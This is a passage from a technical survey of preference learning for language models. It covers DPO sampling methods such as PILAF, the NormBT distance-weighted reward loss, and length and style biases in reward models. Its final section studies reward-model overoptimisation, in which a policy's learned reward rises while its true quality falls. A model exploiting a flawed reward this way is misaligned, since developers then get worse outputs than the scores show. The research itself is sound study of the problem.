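π⁻ interpolates between the policy and the reference, and π⁺ extrapolates beyond the policy. Suppose there are two possible next tokens, and the policy gives one of them a 60% probability while the reference gives it 30%. At β = 0.1, π⁺ gives this token 63% and π⁻ gives it 57%. The difference is small for one token but builds up over hundreds. The result only approximates the tilted policy, because the right probability for an early token also depends on the implicit rewards of all its possible continuations.

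Labelling and training then proceed as in ordinary DPO, so the judge does the same amount of work. Generating a response from a tilted policy requires running two models, so the average pair takes as much compute as three ordinary responses instead of two. PILAF adds no settings to tune, because β already appears in J.

Feng and colleagues justify replacing Z⁺ and Z⁻ with 1 by noting that e^(r_θ) stays close to 1 when β is small enough. But if all implicit rewards were that close to zero, the predicted gaps would be small too, leaving little difference in slope to correct. Their own results also don't meet this condition. The average implicit reward over a policy's responses is β times its KL divergence. In one of their experiments, this average was 2.5 for the final policy, so Z⁺ averaged at least e^2.5 ≈ 12. The sampling depends only on the product Z⁺Z⁻, which can still be near 1 if all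 responses to a prompt have similar implicit rewards. Otherwise the product is above 1, and PILAF uses the tilted pair too rarely.

Dropping the prompt weight is more serious when prompts conflict, as in the one-parameter example. For the prompt with a predicted gap of 3, Z⁺Z⁻ is 5.5, so T-PILAF has to raise the prompt's influence by that factor. The choice of pairs contributes a factor of 1.7 and the prompt weight a factor of 3.3. PILAF raises the prompt's influence by a factor of only 1.4. The strengths are then 0.050 and 0.017, so θ still rises and the policy gets worse. PILAF can improve the balance between pairs for the same prompt, but it improves the balance between prompts much less than the theorem guarantees.

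### Experiments

PILAF was the fourth sampling method that Feng and colleagues tested on the 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1, with β = 0.1. They first fine-tuned the model on the preferred responses in Anthropic's "helpful" and "harmless" data (HH-RLHF), and took the training prompts from the same data. They used a Skywork reward model of the same size in place of human judges and calculated J from its scores on about 8,550 test prompts.

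The PILAF paper compares its method with ordinary sampling and two others. Best-of-8 generates eight responses and submits those with the highest and lowest implicit rewards to the judge. The hybrid method, which Xie and colleagues proposed in 2024, draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, and adds an exploration term to the DPO loss.

The iterative test collected pairs in large rounds. Every method used ordinary sampling in the first round, since PILAF is identical to ordinary sampling at that point. The comparison covers the second round. The online test used new pairs at every step, and a second online test started from a policy that the researchers had deliberately overfitted to a fixed dataset.

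| Method | Iterative: reward | KL | J | Online: reward | KL | J | Overfitted start: reward | KL | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −10.16 | 35.20 | −13.68 | −4.96 | 21.50 | −7.11 | −3.95 | 39.85 | −7.93 |
| Best-of-8 | −10.13 | 32.38 | −13.37 | −5.54 | 12.35 | −6.77 | −4.49 | 27.90 | −7.28 |
| Hybrid | −10.51 | 22.86 | −12.80 | −6.42 | 16.46 | −8.07 | −6.00 | 18.20 | −7.82 |
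| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.01 | −12.30 | −4.88 | 15.42 | −6.42 | −3.54 | 26.45 | −6.19 |

(For the hybrid method in the online test, Feng and colleagues print a J of −8.96, but their figures for reward and KL divergence give −8.07. It comes last either way.)

PILAF had the highest reward and the highest J in all three tests. Most of its advantage in J over ordinary sampling came from staying closer to the reference policy, with lower KL divergence accounting for about 74% of the difference in the iterative test, 88% in the online test and 77% with the overfitted start. This fits the theory, because T-PILAF gives much more weight to implicit gaps that have grown too wide. But the experiments don't rule out a simpler explanation. A quarter of PILAF's responses come from π⁻, which is closer to the reference policy, and comparisons with such responses might restrain the policy for other reasons.

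In the iterative test, PILAF reached the other methods' final rewards with about 40% less training. Feng and colleagues take this to mean that it needs fewer labels as well as less computation. However, the judge labelled all of a round's pairs before training on them started, so PILAF would need fewer labels only if a smaller set would have worked as well. The online test is better evidence about labels because it uses them up as training proceeds. There, PILAF and best-of-8 followed similar curves of reward against KL divergence, but PILAF got further in the same number of steps, so its advantage over best-of-8 was mainly speed. It also generated fewer responses per pair.

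All of this evidence comes from one model size and one dataset, with a single result per method and no measure of variation between runs. There seem to be no independent replications. The simulated judge also follows the Bradley–Terry model by design, so the tests don't cover judges who disagree or choose inconsistently.

The simulated judge is probably also more decisive than people. On its scale, the average rewards of the final PILAF policies in the iterative and online tests differ by 4.9, which corresponds to a preference rate of over 99%. The agreement rate of InstructGPT's labellers implied a typical gap of only about 1.6, at which the flattening is moderate. Correcting for flattening may therefore help less with human labels.

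Finally, the reward model that labelled the pairs also evaluated the policies, which can mislead. When Oh and colleagues trained policies with a weak reward model as the judge, the policies often won more than 90% of that judge's comparisons, while their accuracy on general benchmarks fell by more than 10 points. Skywork is a much stronger judge, and PILAF's low KL divergence is reassuring, but benchmarks or a second judge would have made a better test.

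### The earlier sampler of Shi and colleagues

Before PILAF, Shi, Zhou and Du (2024) used sampling in proportion to 1/σ′ to speed up convergence in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*. They assumed that each response has its own parameter, that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that training follows the exact gradient. They prove that if both responses are drawn from a uniform distribution, the error in every gap is at most 0.588^T after T steps. They also construct a case with three responses in which uniform sampling shrinks the error by at most a constant factor per step.

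Like T-PILAF, the mixed sampler adds pairs from two distributions tilted by the implicit reward, but it starts from the uniform distribution instead of the current policy. With the right step size, each update cancels the linear part of the error, leaving only a part proportional to the square of the error. The bound after T steps becomes 0.611^(2^T − 1). After five steps it is about 0.0000002, compared with 0.07 for uniform sampling. With noisy gradients the advantage is smaller, because the error can't fall far below the noise level.

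For language models, Shi and colleagues draw the tilted responses from distributions proportional to π_θ^(3/2) · π_ref^(−1/2) and π_θ^(1/2) · π_ref^(1/2). These exponents match PILAF's only when β = 0.5. At β = 0.1, PILAF's tilt is one-fifth as strong. The developer also has to estimate the largest reward gap to choose the mix of tilted and ordinary pairs.

Over three rounds of training, repeated with three random seeds, their method won 80.7% of comparisons with the reference model on the Safe-RLHF test set. Their headline improvement of 7.4 points is over DPO with pairs from the reference policy, which won 73.3%. But ordinary on-policy sampling won 78.3%, so the new sampler added only 2.4 points. On a second dataset, their method won 84.4% and on-policy sampling won 83.5%, a difference smaller than the variation between seeds. These results support the same idea as PILAF's but suggest a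 smaller effect. Feng and colleagues left this sampler out of their experiments because it has more settings to tune, so it is unclear which works better.

Shi and colleagues also point out that drawing one response from the policy and one from the reference, as the hybrid method does, resembles using only the tilted half of their sampler, but the tilt is usually the wrong size. Compared with independent draws from a distribution halfway between the two policies, the hybrid method favours wide gaps by a factor that grows like e^(|Δr_θ|/2β). At β = 0.1 that is e^(5|Δr_θ|), while cancelling the slope requires only e^(|Δr_θ|). The hybrid method therefore produces very lopsided pairs once the policy has moved far from the reference, which may be one reason for its low rewards in Feng and colleagues' experiments.

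### Choosing the first round of pairs

Since PILAF can't improve the first round, a developer who collects all the labels at once gains nothing from it. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) addresses this case by generating a large pool of responses from the reference policy and choosing which pairs to send to the judges before any labels exist. This makes sense because generating another response costs much less than having a person compare two.

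Like T-PILAF's statistical theorem, Han and colleagues' method depends on the curvature of J. Near the best policy, a parameter error e lowers J by about ½eᵀHe, where H is the curvature of −J. The average drop in J is therefore about half the trace of the product of H and the estimate's covariance, which depends on which pairs the judges see. Han and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds of this form on the shortfall in J after DPO training, and choose pairs to make the trace small. In simulations and in language-model tests on film reviews and Anthropic's data, their designs needed fewer labels than common ways of choosing pairs. Like Feng and colleagues' theory, theirs assumes the Bradley–Terry model and a policy that can represent the true reward. A developer could combine the two methods by using this design for the first round and PILAF for later ones.

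### When the sampler isn't the problem

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, whose authors include the three who proposed the 2024 sampler, restates T-PILAF's theorem in terms of objectives. For each prompt, the gradient of online DPO is proportional to that of −J plus a term that depends on the squared errors in the gaps. The paper warns that this term can become large when rewards are large or the policy fits them poorly, and that training may then converge slowly or diverge. Consistent with this warning, a small test with GPT-2 Large multiplied the judge's rewards by 0.4, 1 and 4 and found that the advantage of two-stage training with a separate reward model over online DPO grew with the multiplier.

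The same paper constructs the case, described earlier, in which a restricted policy class leaves online DPO stuck at the reference policy even with PILAF's pairs. PILAF can't help there because its pairs are ordinary pairs whenever the policy equals the reference. In the one-parameter example, where one predicted gap was already 3 when training started, T-PILAF removed most of the error in the endpoint. It can therefore reduce the harm from a policy that is too simple, but with no guarantee. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* changes the DPO loss instead. Its method, AuxDPO, adds auxiliary variables to move the solution towards that of two-stage training. AuxDPO outperformed DPO in tests on simple problems and language models.

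PILAF faces a further difficulty when the reward model is separate from the policy. Feng and colleagues extend T-PILAF to this setting by tilting the policy with the reward model's scores, again assuming a fully retrained policy. Their practical version, which they did not test, still mixes the logits of the policy and the reference. If policy training stops early, these logits imply different gaps than the reward model does, so the sampler corrects for the wrong slopes.

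Chen and colleagues proved that DPO's solution depends on the sampler when no single reward explains the judges' choices. In that case, T-PILAF's theory gives no reason to expect its pairs to produce a better compromise than ordinary pairs.

Even under the Bradley–Terry model, ordinary pairs may be good enough if each round of training is long. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, study DPO that draws a new batch of ordinary pairs from the current policy in each round. They assume that the implicit reward is linear in known features and can match the true one, and they prove that with large enough batches the policy approaches the best one exponentially fast in the number of rounds. Each round brings the policy closer to the best one, so the next batch contains more of the responses that the best policy favors.

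This doesn't contradict Feng and colleagues, because Kim and colleagues assume that every round completely minimises the loss on its batch, so the direction of individual steps makes no difference. Feng and colleagues' gradient theorem matters most when a developer takes only a few steps on each batch, as in online DPO. Kim and colleagues also propose a sampler that mixes policy responses with a set of comparisons designed before training, and it is guaranteed to converge in two rounds. Like Han and colleagues' design, it lets the developer plan comparisons before the policy has learned anything about the reward.

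## Pairs that pull too hard or too weakly on the gradient

Two pairs sampled equally often can still change the parameters by very different amounts. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai et al., 2026) traces much of this difference to the distance between the network's representations of the two responses in a pair. A pair can produce a large update because the model predicted its label badly, or just because those representations are far apart.

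### Error times distance

In the standard reward model, a linear head computes the score w·h(x, y) from the final layer's representation h(x, y). For one pair, let Δh be the chosen response's representation minus the rejected one's, and let D be the length of Δh, called the *representation distance*. The gradient of a score with respect to w is h itself, so the head's part of the pair's gradient is (σ(d) − 1)Δh. Its length is exactly

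(1 − σ(d)) · D.

The first factor is the prediction error, the probability that the model gives to the response the judge rejected.

For the rest of the network, let J⁺ and J⁻ be the derivatives of the two representations with respect to its parameters. This part of the gradient is (σ(d) − 1)(J⁺ − J⁻)ᵀw. Xie and colleagues assume that similar representations have similar derivatives, so that ‖J⁺ − J⁻‖ ≤ L·D for some constant L. Since the head's part alone gives a lower bound, the length of the full gradient then lies between

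(1 − σ(d)) · D and (1 − σ(d)) · D · √(1 + L²‖w‖²).

The assumption could fail, because two texts can have nearly the same final representation even when those representations depend on the parameters in different ways. In practice, the distance between the representations is a good guide to the length of the difference between the two full score gradients. The correlation between them was 0.93 for a Gemma model. For a Llama model, it was 0.68 at first and 0.93 after some training.

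Suppose the model scores the chosen response 1 lower than the rejected one in two pairs, one with D = 1 and the other with D = 10. The prediction error is 0.73 for both, so the head's gradients have lengths of 0.73 and 7.3. The resulting changes in the score gaps differ even more, because a step along Δh changes a pair's gap by the step's length times D. With a step size of 0.01 and fixed representations, one step moves the distant pair's gap from −1 to −0.27, but the close pair's gap only to −0.993.

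Xie and colleagues looked for this pattern in RewardBench, a test set of response pairs in four categories. Among pairs with similar score gaps, gradients grew steadily with distance. The Reasoning category had the smallest distances and the smallest gradients on average, while the responses in Safety and Chat pairs were much further apart. A typical safety pair contains a refusal and a full answer. One reasoning pair is two programs for finding the largest prime factor of n, which differ only in one check, where the correct program tests whether the candidate factor is prime and the wrong one tests whether n is.

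### Dividing by the distance

Their remedy, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by

μ_t/(D + ε),

where μ_t is a running average of the distance and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. After each batch, the new average is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the batch's mean distance. Training treats the weight as a constant, so the network can't lower the loss by changing the distances. If μ_t is 5.5 in the example, the weights are 5.5 and 0.55, and both head gradients have a length of 4.0. The distant pair's gap still moves ten times as far as the close one's, compared with a hundred times before.

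The researchers trained reward models from Gemma (2 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion), using 80,000 pairs from either Unified-Feedback, a broad mixture of public datasets, or Skywork's curated collection. The table shows the change in RewardBench accuracy, in percentage points, when NormBT replaces the ordinary loss.

| Model and data | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
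|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Unified-Feedback | +0.6 | −0.6 | 0.0 | +5.3 | +1.3 |
| Llama, Unified-Feedback | +1.4 | −0.1 | +2.5 | +5.2 | +2.3 |
| Gemma, Skywork | +2.5 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +3.3 | +1.5 |
| Llama, Skywork | −2.2 | +0.4 | −1.1 | +7.6 | +1.2 |

(For Llama on Unified-Feedback, Xie and colleagues print a baseline average of 75.24, but the four scores average 74.70, which gives the gain shown here.)

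The gains are concentrated in Reasoning, as expected from the analysis. With five random seeds and half as much data, the Reasoning gain was 5.2 points with a standard error of 2.1, so it is probably real but its size is uncertain. The new loss also helped on harder benchmarks, raising the average on RewardBench 2 from 30.1% to 34.2%. When the Gemma reward models picked the best of up to 402 responses, a larger reward model scored the NormBT models' picks higher. Nobody has yet reported training a policy with a NormBT reward model.

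NormBT raised the average for Gemma on Unified-Feedback from 72.3% to 73.6%, more than the other changes to the loss did. Multiplying the loss by the margin gave 72.5%, while putting a margin inside the sigmoid lowered the average to 71.2% and label smoothing lowered it to 70.0%. Clipping large gradients gave 72.7% and about half of NormBT's gain in Reasoning, so limiting the largest updates may explain part of NormBT's benefit.

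In the ablations, NormBT was sensitive to how distance was measured. Using cosine similarity, or representations averaged over all tokens, gave worse results than the ordinary loss. Removing the running average lowered the average score to 67.8%. That average multiplies every pair in a batch by the same number, so removing it changes only the size of each step, not the relative weights of the pairs. Step size therefore mattered more here than the imbalance between pairs that NormBT was designed to correct. Xie and colleagues tuned the learning rate of the ordinary loss, which makes the main comparison fairer. They used plain gradient descent with momentum, so the results may differ with Adam.

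### Is unequal influence a bias?

Representation distance doesn't bias the reward that the fit converges to when the network can represent r*. The distance between two responses is the same whichever one the judge prefers, so NormBT's weight has the same effect as changing how often judges see each pair. The ordinary loss and NormBT therefore have the same population target and differ only in how training approaches it.

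If the network can't represent r*, dividing by distance changes which reward minimizes the loss, sometimes for the worse. Suppose the reward can only be a weight times the length of the answer. In half of the pairs, the lengths differ by one unit and judges prefer the longer answer 73% of the time. In the other half, they differ by ten units and judges prefer the longer answer 43% of the time. The ordinary fit gives length a weight of −0.020, and dividing by distance changes this to +0.058. The predicted preference for the longer answer in the distant pairs then rises from 45% to 64%, further from the actual 43%. The prediction for the close pairs hardly improves, rising from 49% to 51%.

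Large distances can also be useful. A label's information about the parameters grows with the square of the gradient difference g, which is Δh for the linear head. If the true reward is linear in a fixed representation, the ordinary fit uses the labels most efficiently. For example, if half of the pairs differ by 1 in some feature, half differ by 10, and all are nearly evenly matched, NormBT's weights would require about 1.7 times as many labels for the same precision.

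The argument for NormBT is stronger when the representation has to improve. A network may give a correct program and a subtly wrong one almost the same representation because it hasn't learned to detect the error. Because the distance between the two representations is small, the ordinary loss gives weak updates on the pairs that could teach the network to detect it.

A small distance can also mean that the responses are equally good, in which case the label is mostly noise. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their method could amplify this noise, but argue that hard but meaningful pairs are more common in their data, which are mostly human-annotated or curated and exclude pairs with identical ratings. This argument doesn't extend to pairs drawn from a policy late in training, since many of them are paraphrases of one answer. With the ordinary loss, a random label on two paraphrases barely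 affects the parameters, but NormBT makes the update as large as for any other pair with similar predicted rewards. A developer could check whether close pairs are meaningful by having two judges label a sample of them. The judges should nearly always agree when one response is a broken program, but only about half the time when the responses are paraphrases.

### Cues that predict the label

Distance affects how strongly a pair pulls on the parameters, but the pull can also be towards the wrong feature. The loss rewards any feature that helps predict the label, whether or not it makes an answer better. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier work which found that judges chose the longer response 56% to 63% of the time across open preference datasets. If the figure is 60%, a model that gives both responses the same score can lower its average loss from 0.693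 to 0.673 just by scoring the longer one 0.41 higher.

Other such cues include the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text and word overlap, which *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures alongside length.

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, study when such cues keep their influence with unlimited data. They assume that quality alone determines preferences and replace the sigmoid in DPO's gradient with a straight line. They prove that a cue "generically" gets a non-zero weight if it differs on average between chosen and rejected responses, or if it is correlated with differences in quality. However, if the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with a reward that depends only on quality features the policy can use, the effects of the average difference and the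 correlation cancel, and the cue's weight is zero. This is the earlier result that the fit recovers r* when the network can represent it.

A cue therefore keeps its weight in the limit only if it helps predict the label beyond what the network's own measure of quality can. This happens when judges really prefer longer answers, in which case the fit is accurate and r* is the wrong standard. It also happens when the network can't measure quality well. Suppose judges always pick the correct solution to a maths problem, and the correct solution is longer 60% of the time. A network that can't check the working does best by rewarding length, which would not improve its predictions if it could check.

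RM-Bench, another benchmark, tests for reliance on style by presenting every correct and incorrect response in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. The correct response has the richer style in Easy comparisons, the styles match in Normal ones, and the incorrect response has the richer style in Hard ones. With the ordinary loss, Xie and colleagues' Gemma model scored 84.6% on Easy and 29.5% on Hard. With NormBT, which corrects for distance, it scored 83.8% and 32.5%, so the correction removes little of the reliance on style.

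### Reweighting by susceptibility

Wang and colleagues instead estimate how each training pair affects this reliance. They start from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma reward model trained on 74,508 Skywork pairs and sample many nearby parameter settings that still fit the data well. For each setting, they record the loss on every training pair and on each RM-Bench split. If settings with a lower loss on some training pair also tend to have a lower loss on the Hard split, giving that pair more weight should lower the Hard loss. To calculate the *susceptibility* of a benchmark loss to a pair, they subtract the average training loss from the pair's loss, take the covariance of the result with the benchmark loss, and reverse the sign.

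Wang and colleagues next chose target changes in the Easy, Normal and Hard losses, in the proportions 2, −1 and −2. They calculated the smallest reweighting of the pairs that would produce them if the losses changed linearly with the weights, then retrained the model with the new weights. About 5% of the weights were negative, and for those pairs they swapped the chosen and rejected responses.

| | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
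|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Three targets | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Fifteen targets | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

The three-target method raised Hard accuracy by 14.2 points and lowered Easy accuracy by almost as much. The method made the model rely less on style but did not make it better at recognising correct answers. Hard accuracy rose by 36 points for chat but only 0.3 for code.

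The method also lowered Easy accuracy by 44 points on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. Wang and colleagues traced most of the fall to 2,112 training pairs in which the judge rejected a short refusal in favour of an answer more than twice as long. The method had treated these pairs as evidence of a preference for length, giving them an average weight of 0.27 and reversing more than a quarter of their labels. Resetting their weights to 1 reduced the fall to 13 points and kept the gain on Hard. The fifteen-target version, which sets separate targets for each subject, reduced the fall to 1.7 points but lost more on RewardBench 2.

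Penalising length alone doesn't work as well. Weights based only on the difference in word count, scaled to match the method's weights, raised Hard accuracy to 72% but cut Easy accuracy to 46% and lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 9.4 points. This was one untuned run, so a gentler length correction might do better.

Unlike NormBT's weights, these depend on which response the judge chose, so they change the population target even if the network can represent r*. This change is deliberate and makes sense if the developer thinks judges reward style too much. But the new target depends on RM-Bench, which is also the main test. RewardBench 2 is only a partial check because the researchers consulted it when choosing targets. *UNMASK* (2026) also finds that length and formatting help predict the labels in parts of RewardBench 2, so a model could lose points there just by ignoring these features.

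Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 GPU-hours. The weights can be reused within a model family, raising Hard accuracy by 16.0 points for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma and 13.6 for a 27-billion-parameter one, but by only 2.8 for Llama 3.1. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses much less compute and needs no retraining. It finds internal features that respond to Markdown and switches them off when the model scores a response, which raised Hard accuracy by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models.

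Better data has raised scores far more than either method. Wang and colleagues reproduce results for the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model trained on 26 million curated pairs, which scores 95.0% on Normal and 86.5% on Hard, compared with 74.2% and 49.3% for its predecessor. The large gain on Normal, where style gives no help, suggests that the newer model relies less on style partly because it judges content better.

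### Removing one cue can strengthen another

Curating data to remove a bias can also overcorrect. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) padded correct answers to school maths problems from an average of 171 words to 477. Padding made an older reward model more likely to prefer a correct answer to a wrong one, but it made several newer models, trained on data curated to remove the preference for length, less likely to do so. They reduced both errors by finding the average difference between the representations of padded and concise answers and removing that direction before the score head. The same approach did not work well for sycophancy, which doesn't seem to lie along a single direction.

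Correcting for one cue can also push the policy towards another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) added a length penalty to the reward while training a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy. The policy's answers became shorter, but more overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels.

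Adding ties is a more targeted way to weaken a cue. Moya and colleagues created pairs of equally good responses that differ in the cue and labeled them at random, so that any reliance on the cue raises the loss. They tested this on a language model that chose between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined a hotel's quality, while details such as lobby size only correlated with it. When they reversed those correlations at test time, accuracy was 64% with ordinary DPO and 87% with ties. Accuracy on the original distribution stayed at 92%.

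Ties also differ in how much they contribute to the gradient. If m is the implicit reward gap between the tied responses, the average gradient over both possible labels is proportional to tanh(m/2), so it is zero when the model scores the two equally. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) therefore pick the ties with the largest gaps, which takes only a forward pass through the policy and the reference. Under a Gaussian model of how the cues vary, they prove that no other rule based on the gaps alone gives a larger expected first-order reduction in reliance on the cues. In their experiments, this selection needed fewer pairs than random selection to achieve the same effect.

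## Reward models after the policy has moved, and how to test them

Developers often fit a reward model once, to pairs from an early policy, and then use it to score responses from every later policy. Training makes high-scoring responses more common, so the policy soon produces responses that rarely appeared in the comparisons. The scores keep rising, but beyond some point the responses get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) call this *overoptimisation* in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

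### An old fit on new responses

This example again uses short, medium and long answers with true rewards of 0, 2 and 1, and a reward model that can only add a fixed amount w for each step up in length. The first policy produces the answers with probabilities 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. Pairs of different answers from this policy usually contain a short one and a medium one, so fitting the reward model to unlimited labels gives w = 1.28. The table shows the best policy for this learned reward at several values of β, with the first policy as the reference.

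| Policy | Short | Medium | Long | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 60% | 35% | 5% | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| β = 1 | 24% | 50% | 26% | 1.30 | 1.26 |
| β = 0.5 | 4% | 34% | 62% | 2.01 | 1.29 |
| β = 0.25 | 0% | 4% | 96% | 2.50 | 1.04 |

The learned reward rises with each row, while the true reward peaks and then falls. More labels on the original pairs wouldn't help, because w = 1.28 is already the limit for those pairs. The β = 0.5 policy mostly produces medium and long answers. Fitting the reward model to pairs from this policy gives w = −0.36, so the refitted model would penalise length.

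Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) make the general argument in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Let θ° minimise the population loss on pairs from the first policy, π¹, and let θ* minimise it on pairs from a later policy, πⁱ. By definition, θ° can't have a lower loss than θ* on the new pairs. Extra labels on old pairs only bring the estimate closer to θ°, so the policy gradient, which depends on the learned reward, generally stays wrong even with unlimited old data.

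The argument assumes that no reward function in the family matches the judges' true reward, r*. If r* is in the family and the old pairs cover every response, θ° already reproduces every reward gap, so it is also the best fit on the new pairs. Any remaining problem comes from too little data on responses that the first policy rarely produced.

### What finite data add

With limited data, even a correct family of reward functions leaves large errors on rare responses, and training raises the probability of those that the reward model overrates. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* derives how much a policy can gain from M comparisons. It treats the true rewards as independent normal variables with standard deviation s, and assumes that each response suits a given prompt with probability p. A policy whose KL divergence from the reference is at most K can then gain at most s√(2K).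 The comparisons also limit the gain. They involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the best of that many normal draws lies at most about s√(2 log(2pM)) above the average. The two limits together give

gain ≤ s√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The paper also constructs datasets and policies whose gain grows at the same rate. The KL divergence worth allowing therefore grows only logarithmically with the number of comparisons, so doubling the dataset adds about 0.7 to it. If p = 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit on the gain by less than 40%.

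In experiments with a 0.6-billion-parameter reward model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) fitted the highest true reward with an R² of 0.992, and log M fitted it almost as well, with 0.990. The test prompts were new, so the gains depended on the network generalising from other prompts. The theory represents this generalisation only crudely, through responses that suit several prompts. The experiments therefore support slow growth more strongly than they support the theory's explanation of it.

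### Reweighting the old pairs

Ackermann and colleagues correct for the shift without new labels. They multiply the loss on each old pair by its *importance weight*,

w(x, y⁺, y⁻) = [πⁱ(y⁺ | x) · πⁱ(y⁻ | x)] / [π¹(y⁺ | x) · π¹(y⁻ | x)].

This weight is how many times as often the new policy would produce the pair as the old one. The probability of the judge's choice is the same under both policies, so it cancels. The weighted average loss on old pairs then equals the ordinary average loss on new ones. In the example, medium–long pairs get a weight of about 12 and short–medium pairs about 0.07, and refitting to the old labels with these weights gives w = −0.36.

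The new fit is accurate only near the policy it was made for. Training on it at β = 0.5 with the first policy still as the reference would make the policy favour short answers, and its true reward would fall to 0.45. With the later policy as the reference, the true reward rises from 1.29 to about 1.33. Ackermann and colleagues therefore move the KL reference to the current policy at each refit.

For responses of realistic length, the weights vary widely. Suppose a pair has two responses of 200 tokens each, and every token is slightly more likely under the new policy, with a log ratio of 0.01. The log ratios add up to 4, so the pair's weight is e^4 ≈ 55. A pair whose tokens are less likely by the same amount gets a weight of 1/55, so the first pair counts about 3,000 times as much as the second.

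If the logarithms of the weights are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, the effective size of a weighted dataset is about e^(−4), or 1.8%, of its actual size. Ackermann and colleagues prove that the weighted fit approaches the best fit on the new pairs as the data grow, but their error bound is proportional to the largest possible weight. If that weight is 55, the same guarantee could require about 3,000 times as many pairs as with equal weights.

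*Flattening* reduces the variance by replacing w with w^η, where η lies between 0 and 1. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) explains that a smaller exponent gives a more stable estimate but moves it towards the unweighted fit. At η = 0.5, a weight of 55 becomes 7.4.

For language models, Ackermann and colleagues use η = 0.001, which turns a weight of 55 into 1.004. They also divide by a mixture of the old and new pair distributions, which caps the weight at 10 before flattening and at 1.0023 afterwards. Pairs that have become much less likely can lose more influence, but even a log ratio of −100 reduces the weight only to 0.90. The refit is therefore close to ordinary training on the same data.

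### Staged refits in practice

In theory, the reward model needs refitting after every policy update, but Ackermann and colleagues refit it only after every 100,000 training samples to save computation. They tested the method on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts to summarise, and on shortened tasks from AlpacaFarm, a collection of chatbot instructions. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model labelled the pairs and judged the final policies. The table shows how often each policy beat the dataset's reference answers. The baseline is ordinary reinforcement learning with PPO, or with the related algorithm GRPO for the largest model.

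| Task and policy | Baseline | DPO | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 43.7% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| TL;DR, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 76.1% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 64.8% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| TL;DR, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 70.3% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| AlpacaFarm, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 12.4% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 67.6% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

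The three-stage method beat the baseline everywhere, though only by about three points on AlpacaFarm. It also did better when GPT-4.1 nano supplied both the labels and the final judgements, winning 70.4% of comparisons, while PPO won 57.0%. The first row is an average over three random seeds, and each of the other rows comes from one seed.

Much of the gain seems to come from moving the KL reference. In a single-seed test on TL;DR, PPO won 59.6% of comparisons, and moving the reference without refitting the reward model raised this to 67.5%. The full method, which also refits the reward model, reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. These extra one to four points are hard to distinguish from variation between seeds, which had a standard deviation of about two to three points for this model.

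The ablations also don't include a refit with equal weights. Retraining alone might help, because a newly trained network makes different errors from the one used to train the policy. Other values of η up to 0.03 gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.3%, with no clear trend. The only test with unflattened weights was a two-dimensional toy problem, in which three stages came close to the best policy while PPO stagnated. These results support training in stages with a moving reference, but they provide little evidence on whether importance weighting helps with language models.

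### Substitutes for reweighting

Weighted Preference Optimization (*WPO*, 2024) also gives old pairs more weight if the current policy is likely to produce them. It multiplies the DPO loss by πⁱ(y⁺ | x) · πⁱ(y⁻ | x), without dividing by the probabilities under the first policy. Ackermann and colleagues point out that this is a correct importance weight only if the first policy was uniform. Otherwise the method counts common responses twice, once because they appear often in the data and again through their weight. For example, if both policies give two responses probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the right weights are all 1, but WPO's weights change the effective probabilities to 0.94 and 0.06.

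The method may still be a useful heuristic when the first policy's probabilities are unknown. In Ackermann and colleagues' six settings, it beat ordinary DPO in three and lost in three, each time by about three points or less.

Collecting fresh labels removes the need for the weights. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four rounds in which a 7-billion-parameter reward model labelled new pairs from a small policy. The first-round policy's true reward collapsed once its KL divergence exceeded about 200, while policies trained with later reward models kept a positive average reward. Most of the benefit came in the first three rounds. Training on the labels from all rounds worked best, but it also gave the reward model the most data. With the dataset size held constant, mixing the rounds was only slightly better than using the newest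 one.

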